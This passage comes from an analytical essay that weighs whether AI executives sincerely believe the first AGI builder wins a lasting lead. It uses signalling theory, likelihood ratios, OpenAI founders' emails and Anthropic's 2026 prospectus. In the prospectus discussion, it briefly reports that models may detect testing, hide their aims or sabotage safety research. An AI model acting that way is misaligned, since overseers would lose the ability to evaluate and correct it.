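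The categories become coarser as the two people's interests diverge. If the executive wanted to raise the investor's estimate by only two points, he could credibly use five categories. If he wanted to raise it by 25 points or more, even two categories would be too many, because he would say "high" whatever he believed and she would learn nothing. The same is true of an executive who wants as much investment as he can get, whatever the truth. His interests are much closer to those of a co-founder who will share his losses, so the co-founder can learn more than the investor from the same forecast.

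Concern for reputation can discourage false claims. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, noted that someone who expects to deal with the same people repeatedly may report accurately now so that they will trust him later. AI executives speak to the same investors and journalists for years, which gives them some reason to be careful. But reputation is a weak check on the decisive-prize claim, because nobody can tell whether a lead is permanent until someone has built AGI and competitors have had time to catch up, by which time the company will have spent its investors' money.

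Executives also make statements that carry a penalty if they are false. Kartik (2003), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, extends the 1982 model to speakers who have a second channel of this kind, as an executive does who gives interviews and also signs a prospectus. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes another branch of the theory, in which speakers can withhold information but cannot lie, so a listener has to ask why they left something out. If an executive predicts a permanent lead on stage but omits it from a document that carries legal liability, the omission is weak evidence that the executive doubts the prediction, because lawyers tend to remove bold forecasts whether or not their client believes them.

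### Costly signals

A costly signal is an act that is worth its cost only, or mainly, to someone who holds the belief. The idea comes from Spence's work on employers who cannot tell in advance how productive an applicant will be. In his example, some applicants are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2. They can all buy education, which is assumed not to make them more productive. A unit of education costs the less productive applicants 1 and the more productive ones half as much, perhaps because they find studying easier.

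Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A productive applicant spends 0.75 on education to gain 1 in pay, which is worthwhile. A less productive applicant would have to spend 1.5 for the same raise, so he doesn't get the education. Only productive applicants get it, so employers are right to treat it as a sign of productivity.

Education signals productivity only because it costs less productive applicants more. If it cost everyone 0.75, everyone would get it and employers would learn nothing from it. So even a very costly act can reveal nothing about the person who does it.

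An executive's action is evidence that she believes in a decisive prize only if she would expect to gain less from it if she doubted the prize. Suppose a buyer offers her $1 billion for her shares, which will be worth $5 billion if her company wins a decisive prize and $500 million if it doesn't. If she gives the prize a 90% chance, the shares are worth $4.55 billion to her on average, and she should keep them. If she gives it a 10% chance, they are worth $950 million, and she should sell. Keeping them would therefore be a costly signal of belief. But if the shares would be worth $2 billion even without a decisive prize, she would keep them whatever she believed, and an observer would learn nothing from her decision.

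Spence pointed out that a characteristic can be informative about an applicant's ability to do one job but not another. Similarly, an act can be good evidence that an executive believes one part of the decisive-prize claim but poor evidence that she believes another. For example, a company would be foolish to order vast numbers of chips if its leaders thought AI had little value, but the order makes good sense if they expect three or four companies to share an enormous market. The order is therefore evidence that they believe AI is valuable, but very little evidence of whether they expect a lasting lead.

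It also matters whether the executive herself would lose much by being wrong. An executive who commits $10 billion of her investors' money loses little herself if she is wrong, and she gets to run a larger company in the meantime. Giving up her own pay or control would be stronger evidence of belief.

Spence distinguished signals, which people can alter, from what he called indices, such as age, which they cannot. What an executive published fifteen years ago resembles an index, because she cannot now adjust it to suit the investors of 2026. This is partly why Shane Legg's 2009 forecast of when AGI would arrive is better evidence of his beliefs than a new interview would be.

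### Likelihood ratios

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours one explanation over another. To judge sincerity, an observer divides the probability of the evidence if the speaker is sincere by its probability if he is not. A ratio above 1 favours sincerity, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 means the evidence is useless. She then multiplies her starting odds of sincerity by the ratio to get her new odds.

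Suppose she starts with even odds that an executive is sincere, then learns that his company has signed a large contract for computing power. She thinks a sincere executive would sign one with probability 0.9 and an insincere one with probability 0.8, because a company that merely expects to sell a lot of AI also needs computers. Dividing 0.9 by 0.8 gives a likelihood ratio of 1.125, which raises her probability that he is sincere from 50% to only about 53%, even if the contract is worth billions of dollars.

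Now suppose she reads a private message in which he makes the same claim to someone he wants nothing from. She thinks a sincere executive would write such a message with probability 0.6 and an insincere one with probability 0.15. The ratio is 4, so if she started at even odds, the message alone would raise her probability that he is sincere to 80%. If the contract and the message are independent, she can multiply their ratios to get 4.5, which raises it to about 82%. Nearly all of the increase comes from the message, although he gave up nothing by sending it.

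The absence of weak evidence can change an estimate more than its presence would. If the company had refused to buy computing power, the ratio would be 0.1 divided by 0.2, and her estimate would fall from 50% to 33%. Finding no private message in which he made the claim would lower her estimate to 32%, but only if she could be confident that her search would have found such a message had he written one. Outsiders usually see only the few messages that a court or a journalist has made public, and the lawyers and journalists who chose them had their own purposes.

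Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the contract and the message are independent once we know whether the executive is sincere. Often they are not, because an executive who has signed an enormous contract has to justify it to directors, lenders and staff, and may repeat the justification to his friends out of habit. Suppose insincere executives write these messages only when they have such a contract to justify, while for sincere executives the two are independent. The combined ratio is then 3.6, and her estimate is 78%, slightly lower than if she had seen only the message.

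The error is larger when both pieces of evidence are strong. Two independent private messages with a ratio of 4 each would take her to 94%. If the second message just repeats the first to another friend on the same evening, she should stay close to 80%.

All these probabilities are assumptions, and the 0.15 matters most. A critic might argue that executives know a court can order them to hand over their messages, and that a friend may repeat what he hears to people with money. If the critic raises the probability that an insincere executive would write the message from 0.15 to 0.4, the ratio falls to 1.5 and the estimate to 60%. Two people who agree on the facts can reach different conclusions because they disagree about how an insincere executive would behave in private.

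The calculation also depends on which belief is in question. If an executive writes privately that AGI will arrive within three years, the message may have a high ratio for the belief that AGI is near but a ratio of about 1 for the belief in a lasting lead.

### Reading sincerity from language

Executives would be much easier to judge if their choice of words showed whether they were lying. Larcker and Zakolyukina (2012), in *Detecting Deceptive Discussions in Conference Calls*, looked for such signs in 29,663 transcripts of calls in which American companies discussed their quarterly results with investors between September 2003 and May 2007. They labelled a call deceptive if the company later corrected its accounts for that quarter and the correction looked serious. The strictest of their four definitions of "serious" required an enforcement release from the US securities regulator alleging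 fraud or a material misstatement.

They then counted words in categories that earlier research had linked to lying, such as references to oneself, negations and expressions of anxiety. They trained a statistical model on some of the calls to find which categories went with deception, and tested it on the others. The model's score was the chance that it would rank a randomly chosen deceptive call above a randomly chosen truthful one, so guessing would score 50%. Their models scored between 57% and 67%, depending on the definition of deception and on whether they used the words of the chief executive or the chief financial officer.

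Flagging the most suspicious calls works better than chance but is of little use for judging one person. Under the strictest definition of deception, flagging the most suspicious tenth of chief executives' calls caught 24.7% of the deceptive calls and wrongly flagged 9.9% of the truthful ones. A deceptive call was therefore about 2.5 times as likely to be flagged as a truthful one. But only 1.6% of the calls were deceptive by that definition, so about 96 of every 100 flagged calls were not deceptive.

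The method's word lists would mislead anyone who applied them to AI executives. Deceptive chief executives used more extremely positive words and fewer anxious ones. But the extremely positive words include "enormous", "incredible" and "tremendous", which someone who sincerely expects AGI to transform the world will use often. Someone who warns of catastrophe will use more anxious words and so appear more honest, whatever they believe.

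*Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings* (2019), a survey of research on deceptive writing, suggests that some of these signs may only reflect how particular people talk. Larcker and Zakolyukina tested for this by comparing executives' language with their own earlier calls. Their models still predicted deception better than chance, but phrases such as "you know", which had been among the best predictors, no longer predicted it. Larcker and Zakolyukina also acknowledge that they can't be sure the executives knew the accounts were wrong.

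More recent work gives further reason for caution. *Do Earnings Calls Help Predict Financial Restatements?* (Efe, Sapra and Ahmed, 2026) compared 109 calls held before a company corrected its accounts with 218 calls from similar companies that had made no correction. A model using the transcripts scored 63%, while one using only public facts, such as a company's size and losses, scored 65%. Adding the transcripts to those facts produced no detectable improvement, though the sample was too small to rule out a useful one. The wording of the calls may partly have reflected the type of company. The paper also stresses that most corrections fix honest errors.

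How executives sound may be more informative than what they say. In *Lie to me*, Chen and Zhang (2026) used 1,039 calls to predict whether a company would file its accounts late. A checklist of evasive answers scored only 55%, but adding the sound of the conversation raised the score to about 89%. However, a company can file late without anyone having lied. When Chen and Zhang scrambled the order of the sound within each call, a model that used only the sound still scored 83%, so much of what it detected cannot have been how an executive responded to a particular question.

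All of these researchers could check their predictions against later events, such as a correction or a late filing. Nobody has a comparable list of AI executives who did and did not believe in a decisive prize, so nobody can train or test a detector for that belief. Even a perfect lie detector would miss motivated belief, because an executive who has persuaded herself isn't lying.

### Three questions to ask of the evidence

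Outsiders can learn more by comparing an executive's statements with one another and with what she does. Three comparisons are especially useful, and sincere belief, strategic rhetoric and motivated belief would each lead to different results. Outsiders need to make each comparison separately for the claims that AGI is near, that it will be valuable, and that it will give the winner a lasting lead.

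| Question | Sincere belief | Strategic rhetoric | Motivated belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do private and legally binding words match public ones? | Yes, apart from ordinary legal caution | No; the claim is weaker or missing where it brings no benefit or a falsehood would be costly | Yes, apart from ordinary legal caution |
| Does conduct fit the claim? | Yes, even at a cost to the executive | Only where the same conduct would pay if the claim were false | Mostly, but she avoids finding out whether she is wrong |
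| Does the claim move with interest? | No; it changes with the evidence | Yes; it changes with the audience and with what the company needs | Slowly; it is the same for every audience but drifts towards her interests over time |

Comparing what executives say in private and in public can expose a liar, but it can't separate a sincere believer from a motivated one, because both say the same thing in either setting. The best private evidence comes from conversations in which the executive has nothing to gain. Messages between founders who are arguing over money or control are weaker evidence, because each is trying to persuade the other. In a legal filing, an explicit contradiction of the public claim is stronger evidence than a cautious tone, which any company's lawyers would produce.

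An observer can compare an executive's conduct with what a competent executive would do if she expected several companies to share the market. That executive would still raise money, buy chips and hurry, so these acts are weak evidence of belief in a decisive prize. Giving up large and certain profits to gain a few months on competitors is stronger evidence, because she would think it foolish. A motivated believer, who sincerely believes in the prize partly because the belief suits her, may also give up those profits. She is less likely to pay for an honest study of how fast competitors catch up.

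Tracking whether an executive's claim changes with her interests could also help separate all three explanations, but this requires a long record. Companies raise money while the evidence about AI is changing, so she may become more confident during a funding round because the models have improved. Comparing what she tells different audiences in the same month avoids this problem. If she gives investors and regulators incompatible accounts of how long a lead would last, strategy is the most likely explanation. If she only talks to investors about profit and to regulators about safety, she may just be answering their questions. To detect motivated belief, an observer has to compare her reactions to good and bad news over years.

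## Whether private records and legal filings match the public claims

Private records have sometimes shown that business leaders knew their public statements were false. Outsiders can now compare AI executives' public claims with messages that OpenAI's founders wrote to one another, which were released in a lawsuit, and with the prospectus Anthropic has published, which investors can sue over if it misled them.

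### What tobacco and oil companies knew

In January 1954 the main American cigarette makers published a newspaper advertisement, *A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers*, that said, "We believe the products we make are not injurious to health." Nine years later Addison Yeaman, the chief lawyer at one of those companies, Brown & Williamson, wrote in an internal memo that "nicotine is addictive" and that his company was therefore in the business of selling an addictive drug. In April 1994, weeks before newspapers obtained Yeaman's memo, the heads of seven tobacco companies, including Brown & Williamson, swore before a congressional committee that they believed nicotine was not addictive.

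Prosecutors investigated the tobacco executives for perjury but never charged them. Perjury would have been hard to prove because the executives had testified only about what they believed. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, relied heavily on internal documents when she ruled that the tobacco companies had defrauded the public for decades.

Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) made a similar comparison for an oil company in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*. They checked the temperature projections that the company's scientists had reported between 1977 and 2003 against later measurements. Between 63% and 83% of the projections were accurate, depending on the test, and the average projected warming was about 0.2°C per decade. Yet in 2000 the chief executive, Lee Raymond, still said publicly that nobody understood the climate well enough to make reasonable predictions.

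Supran and colleagues show what the company's scientists knew, but not how much of it Raymond accepted. The scientists also published some of their projections in journals, and ExxonMobil denies that it misled anyone.

An equivalent document from an AI company would be a message in which one executive told another that competitors would catch up within six months and that investors shouldn't hear about it. No such message has become public, but that is weak evidence that none exists. Lawsuits forced the tobacco companies to release millions of pages, whereas lawyers chose the OpenAI records for their relevance to a dispute over the company's structure. A forecast is also harder to expose as insincere than a denial. Yeaman's memo concerned the effects of nicotine, which scientists could measure, but an executive who predicts a permanent lead in AI can always say that he has since changed his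 mind.

### The OpenAI founders' messages

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and provided most of its early money, sued the company, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman in 2024, arguing that they had betrayed the charitable purpose of his donations. The case, *Musk v. OpenAI*, went to trial in California in April and May 2026. The emails the two sides released, some of them before the trial, date from 2015 to 2018 and discuss who might build AGI first and what that would mean.

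In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that people would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, and that it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Although the email was private, it doesn't establish that Altman thought it mattered who came first, because he could have written it to raise money even if he had no view on the matter. Musk already feared Google, which had bought DeepMind the year before, and Altman was about to ask him to fund a competitor.

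Musk's own email of February 2016 is better evidence, because it called for spending his own money. He told the other founders that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that it would be very bad news if the company won "with their one mind to rule the world philosophy". He also told them to offer recruits more money, much of which would have to come from him. He might have wanted to hire the best people for ordinary competitive reasons, but he had little need to frighten colleagues who already agreed with him.

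OpenAI announced in December 2015 that it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish their work. On 2 January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, then its research director, contradicted this public position in an email to the other founders. He wrote that "it will make sense to start being less open" as AGI came closer, although sharing everything was the right strategy for now "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied "Yup" to the email.

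The founders were therefore willing to let recruits believe something they did not expect to remain true. But Sutskever's reason was that he took the danger seriously. He was considering a "hard takeoff", in which an AI improves too quickly for anyone to respond, and he worried that published research would help a careless developer start one. The tobacco companies' private records described a danger that the companies publicly denied. Sutskever's email likewise shows that he was more worried about AGI in private than OpenAI's cheerful launch announcement suggested, whereas critics who accuse executives of hype suspect that they are less worried in private than in public.

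### Who would control AGI

In 2017 OpenAI's founders discussed turning it into a for-profit company to raise more money. Musk wanted a majority of the shares, control of the board and the job of chief executive. On 20 September Sutskever emailed him on behalf of himself and Brockman, objecting that these terms could give Musk "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had worried that Demis Hassabis would create an "AGI dictatorship", and they replied that it would be a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could become the dictator instead.

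The fear of an AGI dictatorship that Sutskever and Brockman expressed to Musk is the best private evidence that any of OpenAI's founders believed in a lasting lead. Owning one of several similar companies would not make anyone a dictator, so the fear makes sense only if whoever controls the first AGI can, or at least might be able to, stop others from catching up. Sutskever and Brockman also risked losing Musk's support by raising it, and he answered that he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to it as a non-profit.

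They were negotiating, though, and the fear of a dictatorship gave them a principled reason to refuse terms that would also have left them with less money and influence. It is hard to say how much this weakens the email as evidence of what they believed. People in a dispute usually choose arguments they expect the other side to accept, and Musk had been warning about an AI dictatorship himself. They could also have thought a dictatorship was worth preventing even at a 5% chance, so the email is better evidence that they took a decisive prize seriously than that they thought it likely.

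In the same email, Sutskever and Brockman told Altman that they did not understand why he cared so much about becoming chief executive, and asked, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" They had worked closely with him for almost two years and still weren't sure of his motives, so outsiders should be cautious about inferring them from his interviews.

Altman testified at the trial that when the founders asked Musk who would control the company after he died, Musk suggested that control might pass to his children. If that is accurate, Musk was planning for a company that would still matter a generation later. But Musk was suing Altman, who was recalling the conversation nearly nine years later.

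### Brockman's journal

Brockman kept a journal during the negotiations, and Musk's lawyers obtained it. It ought to be more candid than the emails, since he wasn't writing it to raise money or win an argument. In one entry from 2017 he asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" By the time he testified in 2026, his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion. In another entry he considered telling Musk that the founders were committed to the non-profit, and wrote that if they then set up a for-profit three months later, "it was a lie". OpenAI says Musk's lawyers quoted the journal selectively.

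Brockman's interest in becoming a billionaire does not show that he doubted AGI, since someone who expected OpenAI to win a decisive prize would have had even more reason to think about his share. The entry does make it harder to accept that he cared only about the mission, and it gives some support to the idea that his financial interests influenced his beliefs.

His remark about lying is more useful. It shows that he privately distinguished what the founders might tell Musk from what they might do. Someone who does that probably has his own opinion about how likely AGI is and isn't just repeating what investors like to hear. If he had thought the talk of AGI was a sales pitch, he might have said so in the journal, but such an entry might not have become famous. The entries that did were the ones that helped Musk's case about the non-profit, and doubts about AGI would have been less useful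 to Musk, who had been predicting it himself.

### A lead that looked permanent

Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. That December he wrote to the remaining leaders that without a dramatic change in execution and resources, OpenAI's chance of being relevant compared with DeepMind and Google was "0%. Not 1%." He added that OpenAI needed billions of dollars a year immediately.

By then Musk had failed to bring OpenAI under Tesla's control, and he had less to gain from discouraging its leaders than at the start of the year. He seems to have believed that Google's lead was almost insurmountable. Four years later OpenAI released ChatGPT and overtook Google for a time. This doesn't quite refute him, because he had said OpenAI would need billions, and it had since raised them from Microsoft. But the lead that worried him came from money and staff, so a competitor with enough of both could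 catch up.

In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it did not decide whether Altman and Brockman had deceived him. Its verdict is therefore not evidence about anyone's sincerity. Even a verdict in Musk's favour would have concerned their promises about the non-profit, not whether the founders believed what they said about AGI.

### What a company risks in a prospectus

Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the registration statement, which includes the prospectus, misstates an important fact or leaves out one that investors needed to avoid being misled. They don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. The company has almost no defence, but directors, banks and the executives who signed can escape liability by showing that they investigated properly.

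Private investors, such as those who saw Anthropic's 2023 pitch deck, can also sue for fraud, but they generally have to show that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. A company therefore takes more risk by making a claim in a prospectus than in a pitch deck, and much more than in a podcast.

In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. Omnicare supplied medicines to nursing homes, and its registration statement said it believed its contracts with drug companies were legal. The federal government later accused it of taking kickbacks from those companies, and pension funds that had bought its shares sued.

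The court also described three ways an opinion can still make a company liable. First, a company that writes "we believe" is stating that it holds the belief, so an insincere opinion is a false statement. Second, an opinion can contain a factual claim. A company that says it believes its televisions have the sharpest picture because it uses a patented technology can be liable if it has no such technology. Third, an opinion can mislead by omission. A company that says it believes its conduct is lawful implies that it has a reasonable basis for saying so, and investors may have a case if it never consulted a lawyer or knew that the government disagreed.

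When American courts assess a statement of belief in a prospectus, they ask whether the speaker really held it, which is almost the same question critics ask about AI executives. If Anthropic's leaders wrote "we believe" in a prospectus but messaged each other the opposite, investors could use those messages against them.

Forecasts usually have more protection. A 1995 law shields public companies from private lawsuits over their predictions if they add meaningful warnings, or if the investor cannot prove that the speaker knew the prediction was false. Congress excluded initial public offerings, where buyers have no history of public reports to check a company's forecasts against. Anthropic's prospectus therefore lacked this protection, but now that the company is listed, its executives can have it when they make predictions to shareholders. If they start to predict a permanent lead only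 after the sale, the added protection would be one explanation.

Liability is still a limited test of the decisive-prize claim. Investors in a public offering must sue over the registration statement within three years, and it may take longer to find out whether a lead in AGI is permanent. Courts also tend to dismiss lawsuits over vague enthusiasm, because they assume no sensible investor relies on it.

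### Why warnings are cheap

Leaving out a risk can ruin a company, but exaggerating one rarely leads to a lawsuit. An investor who reads an alarming warning either stays away and loses nothing, or buys at a lower price and gets a good deal if the danger never appears.

Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling 980 million shares at $83, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). If it had left out a risk that later materialised and cut the share price by $30, the buyers could have claimed up to $29.4 billion. If a paragraph about the risk would have lowered the sale price by ten cents, including it would have cost Anthropic $98 million. Anthropic would have done better to include the paragraph if it saw more than a 1-in-300 chance of losing such a lawsuit. A warning in a prospectus therefore suggests only that the company's lawyers did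 not think the risk was negligible.

Companies also have a legal reason to accompany ambitious promises with serious warnings. Courts often hold that a forecast cannot have misled investors if specific warnings came with it, and they apply this rule to initial public offerings too.

Statements about strategy differ from warnings because they can persuade people to pay more for the shares. If a company says that its growth depends on a technology it isn't seriously pursuing, investors who overpaid can sue. Because the law punishes this kind of exaggeration, a statement of strategy that is specific enough to check is better evidence of what a company's leaders believe than a warning is.

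### Anthropic on the value of AI

In its prospectus, published on 26 October 2026, Anthropic says it believes that AI will "rapidly transform every sector of the global economy" (quoted in Saini and Wang, *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs*). It expects the effect to be greater than that of industrialisation, electricity, semiconductors and the internet.

In the 2023 pitch deck, Anthropic wrote only that its models "could begin to" automate large parts of the economy. It made the stronger claim about value in the later document, which exposed it to more liability. A company inflating the claim would probably do the opposite. But the evidence also changed a great deal in those three years, as Anthropic's annual sales grew from almost nothing to tens of billions of dollars. The later claim is also so broad that a judge might treat it as mere enthusiasm. It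 is still reasonable evidence that Anthropic's leaders believe AI is enormously valuable, which few of their critics now dispute.

International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* quotes one of the company's cautions: "We do not expect our revenue will continue to grow at comparable rates." Even someone sure of a decisive prize could have written that line honestly, given how fast revenue had been growing. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, about 12 times what it had been a year earlier, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). If it grew 12-fold in each of the next three years, Anthropic would be taking in about $29 trillion a quarter, roughly what the whole world economy produces in that time.

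### Anthropic on self-improvement

Anthropic mentions AI's role in its own research mostly as a danger. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company as saying that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research". If the models behaved badly, they could damage that work or introduce weaknesses into the next models. Anthropic also wrote that such flaws could be "difficult to detect or remediate", as CBS News reports, and that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate.

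These passages agree with Anthropic's public essay from June, in which the company wrote that recursive self-improvement "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". By itself, the agreement is weak evidence of sincerity, because any lawyer who had read the essay would have put the same risk in the prospectus.

A week later Anthropic went further, writing in an amendment dated 2 November that it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more capable. *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, a UA.News summary of a TechCrunch report, calls the threshold "sharply accelerated AI-driven progress". Anthropic said it had not found any current model to be past the threshold but was still evaluating the data.

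A Romanian account of the same report, *Anthropic avertizează asupra riscului de a pierde controlul asupra inteligenței artificiale*, adds that the company based this on internal evaluations and projections for future models. Anthropic also admitted that it had failed to foresee large accelerations in its own development and might fail again. If it became technically possible for Claude to design future models without substantial human oversight, Anthropic did not expect to be able to let it do so safely.

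The threshold is lower than full recursive self-improvement, so the amendment is consistent with Anthropic's statement in June that "we are not there yet".

The amendment is better evidence of belief than the warnings around it, because Anthropic could have got into trouble by exaggerating or by keeping quiet. Many investors are attracted to a company whose research is about to speed up sharply, so if Anthropic had no internal projections of this kind, people who bought the shares because of that sentence could complain that it was false. A vague statement that acceleration "could" happen might have been misleading if Anthropic did have such projections. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed investors to sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, for describing certain security problems as mere possibilities after it had already found one.

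Suppose an observer thinks there is a 60% chance that Anthropic would add such a sentence if its leaders really expected to reach the threshold soon, and a 20% chance if they did not. The likelihood ratio is 3, so if the observer started at 50%, they should now be 75% confident that the leaders expect to reach it soon. The 20% allows for other reasons to add the sentence, such as the securities regulator asking for more detail or somebody thinking it would help the sale. Anthropic also wrote the definition of the threshold and judges for itself whether it has reached it, so it could be wrong without having lied.

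### Anthropic on falling behind

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who follows AI companies, published a commentary on the prospectus as it stood in October. In his reading, Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and the company claims it will lose to its competitors if it does not achieve this.

If his paraphrase is fair, the statement supports the view that Anthropic's leaders take self-improvement seriously, but it is a claim about what a company needs to survive. A car maker in 1920 could have correctly said that it would fail without an assembly line, yet several car makers had assembly lines and none of them won permanently. Anthropic can likewise believe that it will lose without self-improvement and still expect to share the market with two or three companies that have it too.

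The claim about losing to rivals is also a warning, and almost every technology company warns that competitors may overtake it. The claim's value as evidence depends on whether Anthropic presented self-improvement as its plan or only as another risk.

In 2023 Anthropic told investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". Mowshowitz's ten main conclusions about the prospectus mention no similar prediction. He was looking for statements about recursive self-improvement and competition, so he would probably have featured one that bold. Anthropic now speaks more confidently than in 2023 about how much AI will be worth, but it apparently no longer tells investors that the leaders' advantage will last.

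The omission would be expected if the claim about a lasting lead had been a sales pitch that the company would not repeat where it could be sued. It would also be expected if Anthropic's leaders had changed their minds, as Dario Amodei's forecast of three or four surviving companies suggests. Or their lawyers may have deleted the claim. The lead in AI changes often, and a claim that nobody can catch up would be an obvious target for a lawsuit if a competitor did so within three years. The omission is therefore only modest evidence against the sincerity of the 2023 sentence.

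Nolan quotes the passage that comes closest to describing a prize, in which Anthropic says AI could "concentrate power and wealth both within and between countries". The company presents this as a danger of AI in general. It does not say who would end up with the power, or that being first would determine who does.

According to Anthropic's prospectus, a single special share gives its seven founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters, while a trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the board. International Business Times reports that the founders' share begins to lapse only if the group that holds it has fewer than three founders for 90 days in a row. Mowshowitz expects this to happen well after the date by which Anthropic anticipates transformative AI. The arrangement is weak evidence that Anthropic's founders expect AGI to bring enormous power. People who expected that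 would want to keep control of AGI, as Musk did in 2017, but the founders of Google and Facebook also kept control of their companies when they sold shares to the public.

### Whether Anthropic plays the danger down

Mowshowitz's main complaint is that Anthropic made its technology sound safer than its leaders think it is. He says the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats controlling AI as an ordinary engineering problem, and understates how much it is willing to give up for safety. He writes that Anthropic wants to claim a grand mission and "also sound as much as possible like a normal company".

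The length of the warnings seems to count against him. In the draft that Reuters saw in September, Anthropic devoted about 80 of 261 pages to risks and 48 to its business, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, had devoted about 38 of 277 pages to risks when it sold shares in June. Anthropic also disclosed specific and embarrassing problems. It wrote that its models may notice when the company is testing them, which creates "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", and that models had become better at hiding their aims, so its ability to measure their safety "may decline".

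However, a long list of risks can make the worst ones less noticeable. Anthropic wrote that AI "could" pose existential risks but gave no probability, and "could" covers a one-in-a-million chance as well as a one-in-five chance. Nolan notes that Amodei has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. In the September draft, Anthropic also called safety work "resource-intensive" without saying what it spends on it, although the company had separately disclosed that safety took about 6% of its AI research computing in a sample week in July.

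Fear of lawsuits explains the warnings about cyberattacks and rogue models better than it explains the warning about extinction, because no shareholder would be left to sue if AI killed everyone. Mowshowitz makes a similar point about Anthropic's bonds, which would be as worthless as its shares. Anthropic probably had to mention extinction because its chief executive, Amodei, had discussed it so often. A prospectus that omitted a danger he put at 10% or more would have looked absurd, and investors might have complained after some smaller disaster that the company had hidden what it knew. The warning therefore largely repeats Amodei's earlier statements and should not count as separate evidence that he meant them.

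Sceptics make the opposite complaint, that Anthropic exaggerates what AI will soon do. Some were responding to its June essay on self-improvement. Scientific American reports that sceptics see such statements as a business strategy that draws regulators' attention to the most advanced AI while Anthropic keeps developing it. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, wrote that the big companies were "all jumping on the 'recursive self-improvement' hype train". Another sceptic, Giansiracusa, said he saw no cause for concern and expected AI to keep progressing, perhaps faster.

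Mowshowitz and the sceptics could both be right, because he writes about danger and they write mainly about speed. A company selling shares would like buyers to expect rapid progress and not worry too much about where it leads. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors "to fund a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that safety might not keep up.

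If Mowshowitz is right, though, his finding is evidence against one popular form of the marketing theory, in which some critics say that companies talk about extinction because it makes their products seem powerful. A company that believed such talk had this effect would have described the danger vividly to prospective shareholders. Anthropic, or its lawyers and bankers, seems instead to have treated the subject as something that might put them off.

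Toning down the warning doesn't show that Amodei privately thinks the risk is small either, because lawyers would have wanted dull wording whatever he believed. If a typical investor took "could pose" to mean a 1% chance and Amodei believed the figure was 10%, her estimate after reading the prospectus would be a tenth of his. That gap would fit Jacob Coxon's report that executives are more frightened in private than they sound in public.

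## Whether executives act as if the claim were true

Much of what AI executives do, including the spending that most impresses outsiders, would make sense whether they expected a decisive prize or a market shared by several companies. We can learn somewhat more from their decisions about their own shares and about when to stop training a model.

### What Anthropic has agreed to spend

Anthropic rents most of the computing power it uses to train and run Claude, and it signs contracts years before the capacity is ready. Reported totals for these contracts range from about $450 billion to more than $1 trillion, because journalists counted different contracts at different times.

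The lowest figure comes from The Wall Street Journal, which saw a draft of the prospectus. In the passage Mowshowitz quotes, the newspaper counted around $450 billion in cloud computing agreements over seven to ten years, most of which Anthropic could not cancel. Reuters also worked from a confidential draft and reported at least $518 billion over a decade, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). About 80% of that was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. That share is about $414 billion, close to the $417 billion minimum in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, which covers the published version. Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) adds capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031 and reaches a total of $542 billion to $567 billion.

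The higher figures include deals that Anthropic may be able to leave. Mowshowitz counted roughly $800 billion, as did Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). In early November Anthropic gave its own total of $895.4 billion. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of this is conditional or can be terminated, which leaves about $682 billion in firmer commitments. A week later Anthropic raised the total to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About half of that, $451.6 billion, falls before the end of 2030. Its similarity to the Journal's $450 billion is a coincidence, because the $451.6 billion covers more contracts over a shorter period.

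The best measure of commitment is the money Anthropic owes even if it leaves the computers idle. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) puts this at no less than $276.2 billion for Anthropic's three largest cloud suppliers: $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft.

Anthropic could pay these sums without building AGI. Its annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $67 billion. The $451.6 billion due by the end of 2030 averages about $106 billion a year, so revenue would have to rise by roughly 60% to match the computing bill, and further to cover other costs. Revenue had grown about twelvefold over the previous year.

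### A 5% chance can be enough

In September 2025 Mark Zuckerberg told the Access podcast that it would be very unfortunate if Meta ended up "misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars". But he said the greater risk was building too slowly, because superintelligence might arrive in three years while Meta was preparing for five.

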